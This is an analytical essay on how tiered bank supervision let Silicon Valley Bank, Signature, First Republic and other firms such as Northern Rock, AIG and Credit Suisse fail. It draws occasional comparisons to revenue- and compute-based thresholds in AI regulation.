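US authorities sort banks mainly by total assets, which, like an AI developer's revenue, are easy for an outsider to check. Nobody disputed the size of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), but it spent most of its last five years in a supervisory class originally designed for smaller banks, because the authorities did not move it up as fast as it grew. SVB failed on 10 March 2023, when it and its parent company had about $212 billion in assets. This was the third-largest bank failure in US history.

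SVB's main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The Fed's Board in Washington writes the rules. Twelve regional Reserve Banks do most of the supervising, and SVB's was the one in San Francisco. Three days after the failure, Michael Barr, the Board's vice chair for supervision, asked for a review of what had gone wrong. Fed staff who had not supervised SVB finished it on 28 April. They acknowledge in its *Preface* (Federal Reserve, 2023) that they wrote with hindsight and that a longer review might reach different conclusions.

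### A bank with nervous depositors and long-term bonds

SVB served technology and life-science companies and the venture capital funds that finance them. In 2020 and 2021 these customers raised unusually large sums and deposited much of the money at SVB. The bank's assets rose from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to $113 billion at the end of 2020 and $209 billion a year later. These figures come from the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a report that the Federal Reserve's inspector general, an internal watchdog, must write after a costly bank failure.

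By the end of 2022, more than 94 per cent of the money deposited at SVB was above the federal insurance limit, normally $250,000 per customer. Uninsured depositors have good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of their money into long-term bonds, and its holdings of securities grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose from 0.25 per cent in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent in December. By the third quarter of 2022, SVB's unrealised losses (the fall in value of bonds it had not yet sold) equalled 110 per cent of its capital. A bank can avoid taking such losses by holding its bonds until they mature, but it may have to sell them sooner if depositors withdraw their money.

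The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review lists the failings of SVB's managers and directors first. SVB had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with a breach by changing their assumptions about how long deposits would stay. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against higher rates. Their pay depended on short-term profits and the share price, not on any measure of risk.

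### How the threshold moved

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Fed to set stricter rules, called "enhanced prudential standards," for bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules cover capital, liquidity, stress testing and planning for an orderly failure. SVB approached the $50 billion threshold at the end of 2017, and its managers began discussing the move to the stricter rules with the bank's supervisors.

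In 2018 Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which raised the general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. SVB had lobbied for this kind of change. The law allowed the Fed to apply the standards to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. After the law passed, SVB's managers did not draw up a plan for meeting the standards.

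Two decisions by the Fed determined how the law applied to SVB. In July 2018 the Board raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which by the review's estimate delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. In October 2019 it adopted the tailoring rule, which sorts large banks into four categories by total assets, foreign business, short-term funding from financial markets, and other measures of complexity. SVB entered Category IV, which has the lightest standards of the four, in June 2021.

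Before the changes of 2018 and 2019, a bank faced the full Basel requirements if it had $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB never reached the asset threshold, but it passed the foreign exposure threshold in the spring of 2020, so the earlier rules would have treated it more strictly than its size alone suggests. The Federal Reserve compared the requirements SVB faced when it failed with those it would have faced without the changes.

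| Duty | Under the earlier rules | Under the rules in force in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio (enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress) | Full requirement | None yet; a reduced version due in late 2023 |
| Net stable funding ratio (enough reliable funding for a year) | Full requirement, assuming the Fed had completed a pending rule | None yet; a reduced version due in late 2023 |
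| The bank's own liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly, from July 2022 |
| Unrealised losses on bonds classed as available for sale | Deducted from capital | Not deducted if the bank opted out |
| The bank's own capital stress tests | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
| The Fed's stress test | Every year from 2020 | Every two years from 2024 |
| Capital plan | From April 2019 | From April 2022 |
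| Parent company's plan for an orderly failure | From 2019 | None |

### Light supervision up to $100 billion

The Fed groups banks into supervisory portfolios. From July 2018 the regional portfolio covered banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, up from a previous limit of $50 billion. Fed officials told the inspector general that examiners were expected to supervise banks at the top and bottom of the portfolio's range in much the same way. The Board gave examiners no new training or guidance for the larger banks they now supervised.

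Regional examiners planned their work with a statistical model that recommends how many hours to spend on each bank and each kind of risk. The Fed had built it for community banks with less than $10 billion in assets and had never tested it on regional banks. For 2019 it recommended 4,870 hours for SVB, including 3,920 for checking loans and 50 for liquidity, the risk that later caused the bank to fail. It recommended 50 hours for liquidity again the next year.

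The San Francisco examiners spent more time than the model recommended, but their hours fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020. Because SVB's assets grew from almost $70 billion to $113 billion over the same period, the hours per billion dollars of assets fell by nearly half. When the pandemic began, the Fed paused many examinations and ranked banks by how exposed their customers were to it. Technology companies looked safer than hotels and restaurants, so the Fed treated SVB as low-risk. Examiners cancelled five planned examinations of the bank in the year its assets passed $100 billion.

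Measures suited to ordinary regional banks also made SVB look safe. One was the share of assets funded by "core" deposits, which exclude large fixed-term deposits and deposits obtained through brokers. SVB's huge uninsured current accounts counted as core, so its funding appeared stable. Examiners gave SVB's liquidity a 1, the strongest rating on a five-point scale, every year from 2017 to 2021. In March 2019 they noted that depositors could withdraw their money at short notice and asked SVB to improve its liquidity management, but they kept the rating because the bank had plenty of cash and other sources of funds.

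### Two years between tiers

SVB's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020, but a bank enters Category IV only when its assets average at least $100 billion over four consecutive quarters. SVB met that test in June 2021, when it had about $161 billion.

The Fed assigned SVB to the large-bank portfolio in February 2021, but the regional team stayed in charge until July. The San Francisco Fed asked the Board in March for 12 more supervisors, to make a team of 20. The Board approved half the posts in May and the rest in June. San Francisco chose a team leader in June and two senior managers in August. The team was not complete until August 2022, by which time SVB had $211 billion in assets.

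Supervisors could foresee the change, since SVB was forecasting further growth and planning an acquisition. They held back partly because policymakers and senior Board officials did not want them to "pull forward" the stricter standards by applying them to a bank still below the threshold. Supervisors also had no procedure to follow, because SVB was the first bank to move from the regional to the large-bank portfolio since the standards began. Staff described the change to the Federal Reserve's reviewers as a "cliff effect".

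The outgoing team's last reports made the new team's work harder. In May 2021 the regional examiners rated SVB satisfactory overall and strong on liquidity, based on an examination begun the previous November. The new supervisors started a liquidity examination in August. By 2 November they had issued six findings about basic weaknesses, including in the design of SVB's stress tests and in its plan for raising cash in an emergency.

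They then considered rating SVB's governance as deficient. Other Fed officials thought the evidence was too thin to overturn a satisfactory rating that was only a few months old. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, Board staff waived the 2021 ratings in November so that the team could gather more evidence for a downgrade. SVB received its first large-bank ratings on 17 August 2022, 20 months after it had passed $100 billion in assets. Its governance was rated deficient, while its capital and liquidity were still rated satisfactory. This was SVB's first downgrade by any supervisor since at least 2017.

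Some of the stricter rules had taken effect by then. SVB had to run quarterly liquidity stress tests from July 2022 and repeatedly failed them. Its managers arranged some additional funding but also switched to less cautious assumptions, which hid part of the problem. Supervisors accepted SVB's description of the shortfall as "operational". The shortfall violated a binding regulation, and the review concludes that supervisors should have demanded immediate correction.

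When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices of problems that a bank must fix), about three times as many as its peers had. Nearly half concerned computer systems, data or information security. Six concerned liquidity, and only one, issued in November 2022, concerned interest-rate risk. In 2020 and 2021, examiners had noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed that risk but had raised them only as advice.

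The deficient rating created a presumption that the Fed would take informal enforcement action through a memorandum of understanding, in which a bank agrees to correct its faults. A draft memorandum circulated among the San Francisco Fed, two divisions of the Board and California's banking regulator for more than seven months, and SVB failed before receiving it.

### The run

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Many of its customers shared the same investors and followed the same social media, and they panicked together. They withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion the next day, together about 85 per cent of all deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

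California's regulator closed SVB on 10 March. The Treasury, the Fed and the federal deposit insurer spent the weekend arranging emergency measures to keep the panic from spreading to other mid-sized banks. Two such banks, Signature and First Republic, also failed that spring. By May the insurer expected to lose $16.1 billion on SVB. A bank below the 2018 law's $250 billion threshold had caused the kind of disruption that the stricter standards were meant to prevent.

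### Why the tier lagged behind the bank

Averaging keeps one unusual quarter from changing a bank's tier, and it does little harm when growth is slow. A bank whose assets grow by 5 per cent a year has about $102 billion when its four-quarter average reaches $100 billion. A bank whose assets double every year has about $127 billion at that point. At SVB, where deposits surged, the gap was $61 billion.

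Transition periods then add a delay that stays the same however fast a bank grows. The Fed's first stress test of SVB was due in 2024, at least two and a half years after the bank entered Category IV. In that time, a bank growing at 5 per cent a year becomes 13 per cent larger, while one that doubles every year becomes more than five times as large. A grace period that gives a slow-growing bank time to prepare can therefore be long enough for a fast-growing bank to expand and fail before it ends.

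The pre-2018 rules had similar lags. Under them, SVB would have crossed the $50 billion threshold, measured as a four-quarter average, and its first Fed stress test would have come in 2020. But it would have gone through the transition while it was much smaller. By raising the threshold to $100 billion, the Fed moved the transition into the years when SVB was growing fastest and its risks were building up.

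Pedro Batista, a law lecturer at the University of Leeds, calls the result a hidden grace period. In *When Tailored Bank Supervision Becomes Structured Delay*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of his article *Escalation without enforcement*, he argues that the debate about whether tiered supervision is good or bad misses this problem. He considers tiers sensible, but says a bank that has formally entered a stricter tier may still be treated as leniently as before. Its managers can keep expanding the bank and put off painful changes while supervisors document its problems.

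Batista wants authorities to deliberately choose the length of the transition, link closer supervision to signs such as rapid growth, and justify any waiver that prolongs the delay. He does not offer a detailed scheme, and the SVB case alone is not enough to tell how often tier changes go wrong.

Some of the delay came from the rules and some from decisions officials could have made differently. Regulation fixed the averaging test and the date of the first stress test. But no regulation required the Fed to wait until 2021 to recruit a team, to postpone the first ratings, or to spend seven months on a memorandum. Shorter transition periods would not have prevented these delays.

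California's AI law also relies on a backward-looking figure, the developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer with $100 million in revenue in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would therefore not need a risk framework until January 2029, whatever its models could do. The EU's compute test lags less, because the provider's duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends.

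### Whether tailoring caused the failure

The Fed's reviewers concluded that tailoring, together with a softer supervisory policy, "impeded effective supervision", but they did not say that it caused the failure. *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023), in the American Bankers Association's Banking Journal, quotes their caution that "higher supervisory and regulatory requirements may not have prevented the firm's failure".

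To meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, a bank needs a score of at least 100 per cent. By one set of estimates, SVB would have fallen short at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023, with a low of 73 per cent in September. It would have scored 91 per cent in December, about $8 billion short, and 83 per cent in February, about $14 billion short. The February figures imply that the requirement was based on net outflows of about $80 billion over 30 days. SVB's depositors withdrew or asked for $142 billion in two days, so even full compliance would not have given it enough liquid assets to pay them.

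The rule could still have helped by forcing an earlier correction. SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter and raise it during 2022, before its losses peaked. The reviewers think the bank might have managed its liquidity more actively or chosen different assets. That is plausible, but a published shortfall could also have frightened depositors sooner.

The estimate also depends on SVB's foreign business. bankregblog explains in *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* that the earlier rules applied a roughly 70 per cent version of the ratio to banks with at least $50 billion in assets that fell below both higher thresholds. SVB would have passed the current 70 per cent version in every month that the Fed examined. The reviewers concede that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure under $10 billion to avoid the full rule. In that case,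 SVB would probably have needed little more liquidity under the old rules than it already had.

Stricter capital rules would have made even less difference on paper. Deducting the losses on bonds available for sale would have reduced SVB's capital by $1.9 billion and its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still well above the 7 per cent it needed to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses. Most of its losses were on bonds classed as "held to maturity", and the earlier capital rules did not deduct those losses either. The missing stress tests might have mattered more, but only if they had included a sharp rise in interest rates.

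The case against tailoring is stronger for supervision. If the large-bank programme had still started at $50 billion, SVB would have had a bigger and more experienced supervisory team at least three years earlier. When that team did take over, it found serious weaknesses in liquidity within months. But it did not examine interest-rate risk in depth, even after the Board's analysts identified SVB in June 2022 as one of the banks with the largest unrealised losses. In their ratings letter that August, supervisors took comfort that most of SVB's securities were government-backed. That backing protected SVB against default on the securities, but not against losses from higher rates.

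The inspector general put more weight on such failures by supervisory staff. The report lists several times when examiners should have downgraded SVB, including its March 2019 liquidity rating and the postponed 2021 ratings. It treats the 2018 law and the tailoring rule as one of four reasons regional supervision did not keep up, along with too few examiner hours, too little experience with large banks, and the pandemic pause.

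Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, read this as a rebuttal of the Fed's review. It pointed out that the inspector general blamed tailoring only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and did not blame a less assertive culture. It concluded that making the rules for all banks above $100 billion more alike would be a serious mistake. The inspector general had more time than the Fed's reviewers and more independence from the supervisory staff. But the inspector general's report also attributes the poor handover in 2021 partly to officials' fear of seeming to apply the stricter standards early, and that fear arose from the sharp difference between the tiers. So the two official accounts agree more about the effects of the $100 billion threshold than Davis Polk suggests.

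Other critics say supervisors already had the powers they needed. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, told a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners should focus their considerable existing tools on core financial risks, and that tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough. The mix of open findings and the failed liquidity stress test both support this view. Supervisors could have treated the failed test as a violation under the rules then in force.

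The evidence is less clear on whether their superiors discouraged them. Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required it. In 2021, for example, they dropped a planned memorandum on SVB's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision when the Fed adopted the tailoring rule, says he told staff to stop spending time on routine administrative matters and concentrate on issues such as interest-rate and liquidity risk. Davis Polk notes that the public has no transcript of those meetings to check either account against.

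In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo (2026) doubts that better leadership would be enough. The shortcomings at the failed banks lasted for years under appointees of both parties. Tarullo observes that nearly everyone blamed supervisors in 2023, partly because Congress has never said how safe supervision should make banks, so almost any bank failure can count as a supervisory failure. He argues that supervisors will still fail from time to time, because banks' risks are hard to see from outside and efforts to standardise examiners' work discourage them from using their judgement. If he is right, it is risky to give a middle tier lighter rules and rely on supervisors to notice the exceptions.

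Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later commissioned a new review of the failure from an outside firm, Starling Trust Sciences, and announced its first findings on 18 September 2026. The findings attribute the failure partly to risk aversion and scattered decision-making among Fed staff, and not to deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the September document as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so the document is weak evidence for overturning their conclusions.

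Starling's second report, published on 30 November, draws on interviews with current and former Fed officials. CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main findings. Supervisors knew of SVB's serious weaknesses months before it failed, but none of their many activities dealt effectively with the bank's interest-rate risk. The underlying problems recurred and were not confined to particular officials or policies. Starling plans two more reports, the last in early 2027.

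The review's independence is in dispute. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators told Bowman that Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles and noted that Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes as a Fed governor. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* presents the project as an effort to find shortcomings in supervision, not to assign blame. With that focus, the review will probably reveal more about how examiners behaved than about where the thresholds should have been.

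The two explanations are also hard to separate. When officials postponed SVB's ratings in November 2021, they were being cautious, as Starling's account predicts. But they were also reluctant to contradict a satisfactory rating that the regional team had just given. If the threshold had stayed at $50 billion, that team would probably not have been rating SVB in 2021.

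## Other post-mortems: banks and insurers that were watched too lightly

Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its tier. Two other large US banks, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed within eight weeks of its failure, and neither was in any of the Federal Reserve's tiers. Official inquiries into these failures, and into earlier ones in Britain, Australia and the United States, describe several other ways a dangerous firm can end up with too little supervision. Credit Suisse, which collapsed that same spring, had the closest supervision Switzerland offered.

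### Two banks without a parent company

According to the Federal Reserve, most large US banks belong to a holding company, and the Fed's enhanced standards apply to holding companies and foreign banks. Signature and First Republic had no holding company. Their main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. Signature therefore escaped most of the enhanced standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's analysis of the 2018 banking law, *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023). First Republic had the same legal form, so the same reasoning applies to it.

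Because of this gap, a large bank could face lighter rules than a smaller one. First Republic had $213 billion in assets at the end of 2022. A holding company half that size would have been in Category IV and had to submit capital plans to the Fed and run liquidity stress tests.

It is less clear that the missing standards would have saved either bank. Signature's assets passed $100 billion only during 2021, so it would have entered Category IV around the end of that year, and transition periods would have delayed some of its duties. First Republic would have entered when the categories began and could have faced the Fed's stress test in 2022. But that test's severe scenario assumed falling interest rates on government bonds, according to the Congressional Research Service, and First Republic was vulnerable to rising rates. A holding company might have helped more, because the Fed would have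 become a second supervisor, although the Fed's record at Silicon Valley Bank is not encouraging.

Legal form also created a gap in the checking of what banks tell their shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, must review the annual reports of bank holding companies but has no authority to review those of banks without one. The law gives that job to bank supervisors, but GAO's *Bank Financial Disclosures* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that they do not review the reports for investors' benefit. Shareholders of Signature and First Republic, which had no holding companies, lost more than $29 billion between the end of 2022 and May 2023. Eleven publicly traded banks still have no holding company, and two of them have more than $80 billion in assets.

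Congress could close the first gap by extending the enhanced standards to banks without holding companies. The first part of the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* lists this option.

### Signature: repeated warnings from a team with empty posts

The FDIC assigned each bank a team of examiners who worked on it all year, whereas small banks get periodic visits. Its chief risk officer later reviewed both cases with staff from outside the supervision division. The table uses figures from those reviews (FDIC, 2023), and the hours per billion dollars are calculated from the FDIC's totals.

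| | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Assets, end of 2018 and end of 2022 | $47 billion; $110 billion | $99 billion; $213 billion |
| Uninsured share of deposits, end of 2021 | 92% | 75% |
| Examiner hours per $1 billion of assets, 2018 and 2022 | 222; 143 | 175; 72 |
| Planned reviews cancelled or postponed | About 30% (2017–2021) | None |
| Time taken to issue the 2021 examination report | 347 days | 124 days |
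| Liquidity rating in that report (1 is best, 5 worst) | 3 | 1 |
| Management rating in that report | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated loss to the insurance fund in 2023 | $2.5 billion | $15.6 billion |

Signature lent mainly to property owners and businesses, and from 2018 it also took deposits from cryptocurrency companies. About 60 customers held about 40 per cent of its deposits. The FDIC increased the authorised posts on the bank's examination team from three in 2017 to seven in 2022, but it couldn't keep them all filled. At least one post was vacant 60 per cent of the time, and 17 people worked on the team in about six years. When the lead examiner's term ended in 2021, the New York office advertised the job twice and found no qualified applicant. A supervisor then did the job alongside his own for much of 2022.

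The plans also lagged behind the bank's growth. Examiners based their hours for 2022 on the $85 billion in assets Signature had in March 2021. By the start of 2022 it had $118 billion.

Even this understaffed team found the weakness that mattered. In 2019 it criticised Signature's plans for raising cash in an emergency and its liquidity stress tests, and repeated the criticism in each of the next three years. The bank's managers were generally dismissive. When cryptocurrency deposits exceeded an internal limit of 10 per cent in 2021, the managers raised the limit to 35 per cent of total assets.

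Examiners marked Signature Bank down for liquidity but kept rating its managers satisfactory until the day before it failed. The FDIC's reviewers think a lower management rating would have been prudent from the second half of 2021. It would probably have lowered the overall rating too, which would have supported formal action.

In March 2022 a more experienced group examined how the directors and managers ran Signature, and in May it told them about serious faults. The New York office then held back the letter on these findings for eight months because it had not finished the previous year's examination report. In that report, issued in December 2022, the office called the management satisfactory. In the letter, sent six weeks later, it said that governance needed improvement. The bank had until 9 March 2023 to answer the main findings. It asked for more time and failed on 12 March.

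The FDIC already had a second rating that reflected Signature's risk more accurately. Each quarter it graded the risk that each large bank would pose to the insurance fund if conditions became difficult. It gave Signature a C, meaning heightened risk, from 2017 until mid-2022, while the bank's examination rating remained satisfactory. An official told the reviewers that the two ratings need not agree, because the quarterly grade reflects dangers, such as fast growth, that may not have caused any damage yet. But the FDIC's enforcement guidance relied on the examination rating. A supervisor can measure risk reasonably well and still act too late if the better measure doesn't trigger action.

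On 10 March, the day Silicon Valley Bank closed, Signature's customers asked to withdraw 20 per cent of its deposits. By Sunday, the bank had $7.9 billion of payments pending for Monday morning and at most $3 billion to meet them.

### First Republic: good ratings for a well-regarded bank

At First Republic, the examiners finished every planned review and issued their reports faster than was usual for large banks, so staff shortages explain much less of this failure, although one official complained about vacancies. Total examination hours fell by 11 per cent between 2018 and 2022 while the bank doubled in size. The FDIC's reviewers accepted that larger banks need fewer hours per dollar of assets, but thought the team should have explained the fall more fully.

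The bank lent to wealthy households, often through large mortgages at low rates. It relied on growth to protect itself against rising interest rates, since a steady flow of new loans at current rates would raise its average return. That strategy works only while the bank keeps growing and its deposits stay cheap. Examiners repeated the bank's argument in each annual report without seriously testing it.

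In 2022 the bank's own calculations showed that the strategy was failing. Banks estimate their "economic value of equity", roughly their assets minus their debts, both valued at current interest rates. First Republic's estimate fell from $16.7 billion in March to $6.9 billion in December. By then a further rise in interest rates of two percentage points would have cut it by 117 per cent, to below zero. The bank's limits for such a fall were 20 and 25 per cent. Its managers had discussed smaller breaches in August and October and both times decided to do nothing, and the directors agreed. Examiners learned of the breaches in August but did not hear of the directors' decision until November.

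In May 2022 the FDIC had raised the bank's liquidity rating to 1, the best available, although its uninsured deposits exceeded the bank's own caution level of 70 per cent. The reviewers called this rating too generous. They thought examiners had trusted the managers because the bank had a good record and answered criticism promptly. Some officials also suggested that the team had concentrated on whether the bank's models were sound and paid too little attention to their results.

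First Republic also met every capital requirement throughout. US law obliges supervisors to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls, but nothing comparable applies to uninsured deposits or interest rate exposure. The FDIC's inspector general suggested adding such triggers, so that supervisors would have to act before losses showed up in the capital figures (FDIC OIG, 2023).

Other inquiries point to problems inside the FDIC that its own reviews criticized less harshly. Examiners told Congress's auditors that managers sometimes changed examiners' reports without consulting them or recording the change, according to Reg Report's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024). In Signature's case, New York officials had blamed the delays partly on poor drafts that they had to rewrite. The two accounts may concern different cases, but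 they show how much the explanation can depend on who was asked. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the auditors also warned that the FDIC did not require some of the officials in charge of a bank's case to rotate, which could compromise their independence. By June 2026 the agency had carried out one of the auditors' four recommendations, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

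### Northern Rock: three years between reviews

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that borrowed most of its money from financial markets. When those markets seized up in August 2007, it could not replace its borrowing. It turned to the Bank of England in September, and depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it in February 2008. In March, a BBC report archived by News Sniffer put Northern Rock's debt to the Bank of England at about £25 billion.

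The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, judged each firm by how much harm its failure would do and how likely it was to fail. It classed Northern Rock as high-impact but unlikely to fail. In early 2006 a review panel decided that the bank merited the lightest regime and lengthened the gap between full reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reports that only three of the FSA's more than 2,000 staff worked permanently on the bank, though other teams visited it regularly. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told members of parliament that the three-year gap was inadequate.

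The low probability score did more harm than the longer gap between full reviews. The panel met in February 2006 and the run came 19 months later, so even the old two-year cycle would have put the next full review too late, in February 2008. An annual review would have fallen in February 2007, before the run. The score, however, reduced every other kind of attention as well. Because the FSA thought failure was unlikely, it looked less often and had fewer chances to discover that its estimate was wrong.

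In June 2007 the FSA also let Northern Rock use its own risk models to set its capital requirement under Basel II. The requirement fell, and in July the bank announced that it would raise its interim dividend by about 30 per cent. The models measured the risk that borrowers would not repay. Northern Rock's borrowers mostly did repay, but the way the bank funded itself put it in danger.

The FSA's internal auditors examined its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007 and published a summary in March 2008. A US diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* lists four failings: supervisors had not followed up on the bank's stress testing, their managers had not overseen them properly, too few people worked on the bank, and the FSA had not made sure that supervisors used the information it held. The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons had already found that the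 FSA gave the bank too little time and too few resources, according to Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock*.

The auditors thought Northern Rock was an extreme case among the high-impact firms they examined. The finance professor Jayanth Varma saw a contradiction, since a supervisor that had failed with one unusual firm would not need to overhaul its work on all the others. He also found that the published summary gave no clear evidence of lapses, only criticism that was easy to make in hindsight. His first point is weaker than it looks, because a system that lets one high-impact bank get so little of its supervisors' attention has a general fault, even if no other bank has been neglected as badly.

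### HIH and AIG: two insurers and the wrong supervision

HIH was one of Australia's largest general insurers when it collapsed in March 2001. Its liquidators estimated the shortfall at up to A$5.3 billion. The company had charged too little for its policies and set aside too little for future claims. Claims against builders or doctors can arrive many years after the customer pays the premium, so an insurer can hide this mistake, or fail to notice it, for a long time.

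HIH's supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, opened only in July 1998, with responsibility for banks, insurers and pension funds. It lost experienced insurance staff when the work moved from Canberra to Sydney. It had no reliable way to concentrate its remaining experts on the worst insurers, because it adopted a formal risk-rating system only after HIH collapsed. The solvency test at the time compared an insurer's assets with the insurer's own estimate of the claims it would have to pay, and HIH passed by underestimating its claims.

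A royal commission under Justice Neville Owen reported in April 2003 that the authority had missed warning signs, acted slowly and fallen short of what the public could expect. But it blamed HIH's management for the collapse and concluded that the authority had neither caused it nor been in a position to prevent it. Much of the damage dated from before 1998. Closer supervision in HIH's last two years might have stopped it from selling more underpriced policies, but could not have made the old ones profitable.

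State authorities separately supervised each US insurance company in the American International Group (AIG), an insurance group with about $1 trillion in assets. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency set up to oversee savings banks, supervised the entire group because AIG had acquired a small savings bank.

The dangerous business was in AIG Financial Products, a unit with a few hundred employees, rather than in the savings bank or the insurance companies. The unit had sold the credit default swaps that led Brunnermeier and colleagues to class AIG as systemic. Many of these contracts protected other firms against losses on mortgage securities, and AIG had promised to hand over cash if the securities lost value or its own credit rating fell. Both happened in 2008. The US government committed up to $182 billion to the rescue, though it eventually recovered more than it had paid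 out.

The Office of Thrift Supervision had the authority to examine the unit. Scott Polakoff, one of its senior officials, told Congress in 2009 that the agency had not recognised how much cash the swaps might require. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the agency had not been capable of supervising a group of AIG's size and complexity. The commission also blamed a 2000 law that had largely freed such derivatives from regulation. Even a better group supervisor would have had few specific rules to enforce. State regulators did not prevent all the losses at the companies they supervised either, since AIG's insurance companies lost billions of dollars by lending out their securities and investing the proceeds in mortgages.

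In this case, the firm's main line of business was a poor guide to its risk, and its licences were even less useful. If an AI law sorted companies by industry, regulators could make the same mistake with a retailer or carmaker whose small research unit trained a very capable model. The compute thresholds in the EU and California avoid this because they depend on the model, regardless of its developer's other business. California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company can't stay below the $500 million threshold by putting its AI work in a separate subsidiary.

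### Credit Suisse: failure in the top tier

Credit Suisse was one of about 30 banks that international regulators class as globally systemically important. It faced the strictest Swiss rules on capital, liquidity and planning for failure, and a dedicated team at FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, supervised it. After years of scandals and losses at the bank, customers withdrew huge sums in late 2022 and again in March 2023. The Swiss authorities then arranged its sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs, and holders of about 16 billion francs of its bonds lost their whole investment.

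FINMA published its own account in December 2023. Between 2018 and 2022 it had carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It argued that it had reached the limits of its legal powers and asked for more, including the power to fine banks. A year later, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry held the bank's managers and directors chiefly responsible, but also criticised FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital rules in 2017.

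FINMA knew a great deal about Credit Suisse and could not, or did not, make it change, so lack of attention cannot explain this failure. Signature is a similar case on a smaller scale, since its examiners had recorded the fatal weakness four years in a row. If a higher tier brings more examination but no more correction, it may only produce a longer list of unsolved problems.

Supervisors put banks in the top tier because their failure would do great harm, so they cannot expect every bank there to be safe. The Credit Suisse case therefore does not show that top tiers are useless. The bank's extra capital and loss-absorbing bonds probably made the rescue cheaper for taxpayers. A fair test would require comparing Credit Suisse with the same bank under lighter supervision, which is impossible.

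### What post-mortems cannot show

Inquiries start with a failure and look back for faults. Suppose 50 banks get light supervision and two fail, while five get close supervision and one fails. An investigator who studies only the failures finds twice as many lightly supervised banks as closely supervised ones, but this does not show that light supervision is riskier. The failure rate is 4 per cent under light supervision and 20 per cent under close supervision. These rates would not prove that light supervision is safer either, because supervisors tend to watch the riskiest banks most closely.

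Vacancies plainly harmed the examiners' work at Signature, but they can't alone explain why the bank failed. When the New York office reviewed its 13 large banks in December 2022, seven had teams with more than a third of their planned hours in vacant posts, yet only Signature failed the following spring. The delay in the annual report on Signature is more informative because the FDIC compares it with other banks. It was 347 days, against a median of 167 for large banks under the same kind of supervision.

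Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. The FDIC's reviewers of First Republic tried to judge the examiners without using knowledge of what happened in March 2023, and said they could not tell whether earlier action would have saved the bank. Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, quotes a similar view from Sants, who said the effect of better supervision on Northern Rock's outcome was "impossible to judge".

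Some evidence survives this objection because people wrote it down before the banks failed. In 2020 a presentation to First Republic's own risk committee warned that the bank would need a carefully planned exit strategy if interest rates started to rise. In mid-2022 an analyst at the FDIC's headquarters recommended a worse quarterly grade for Signature, and the New York office refused until the next quarter. Documents like these show that someone saw the danger at the time, but not how many similar warnings about other banks turned out to be false alarms.

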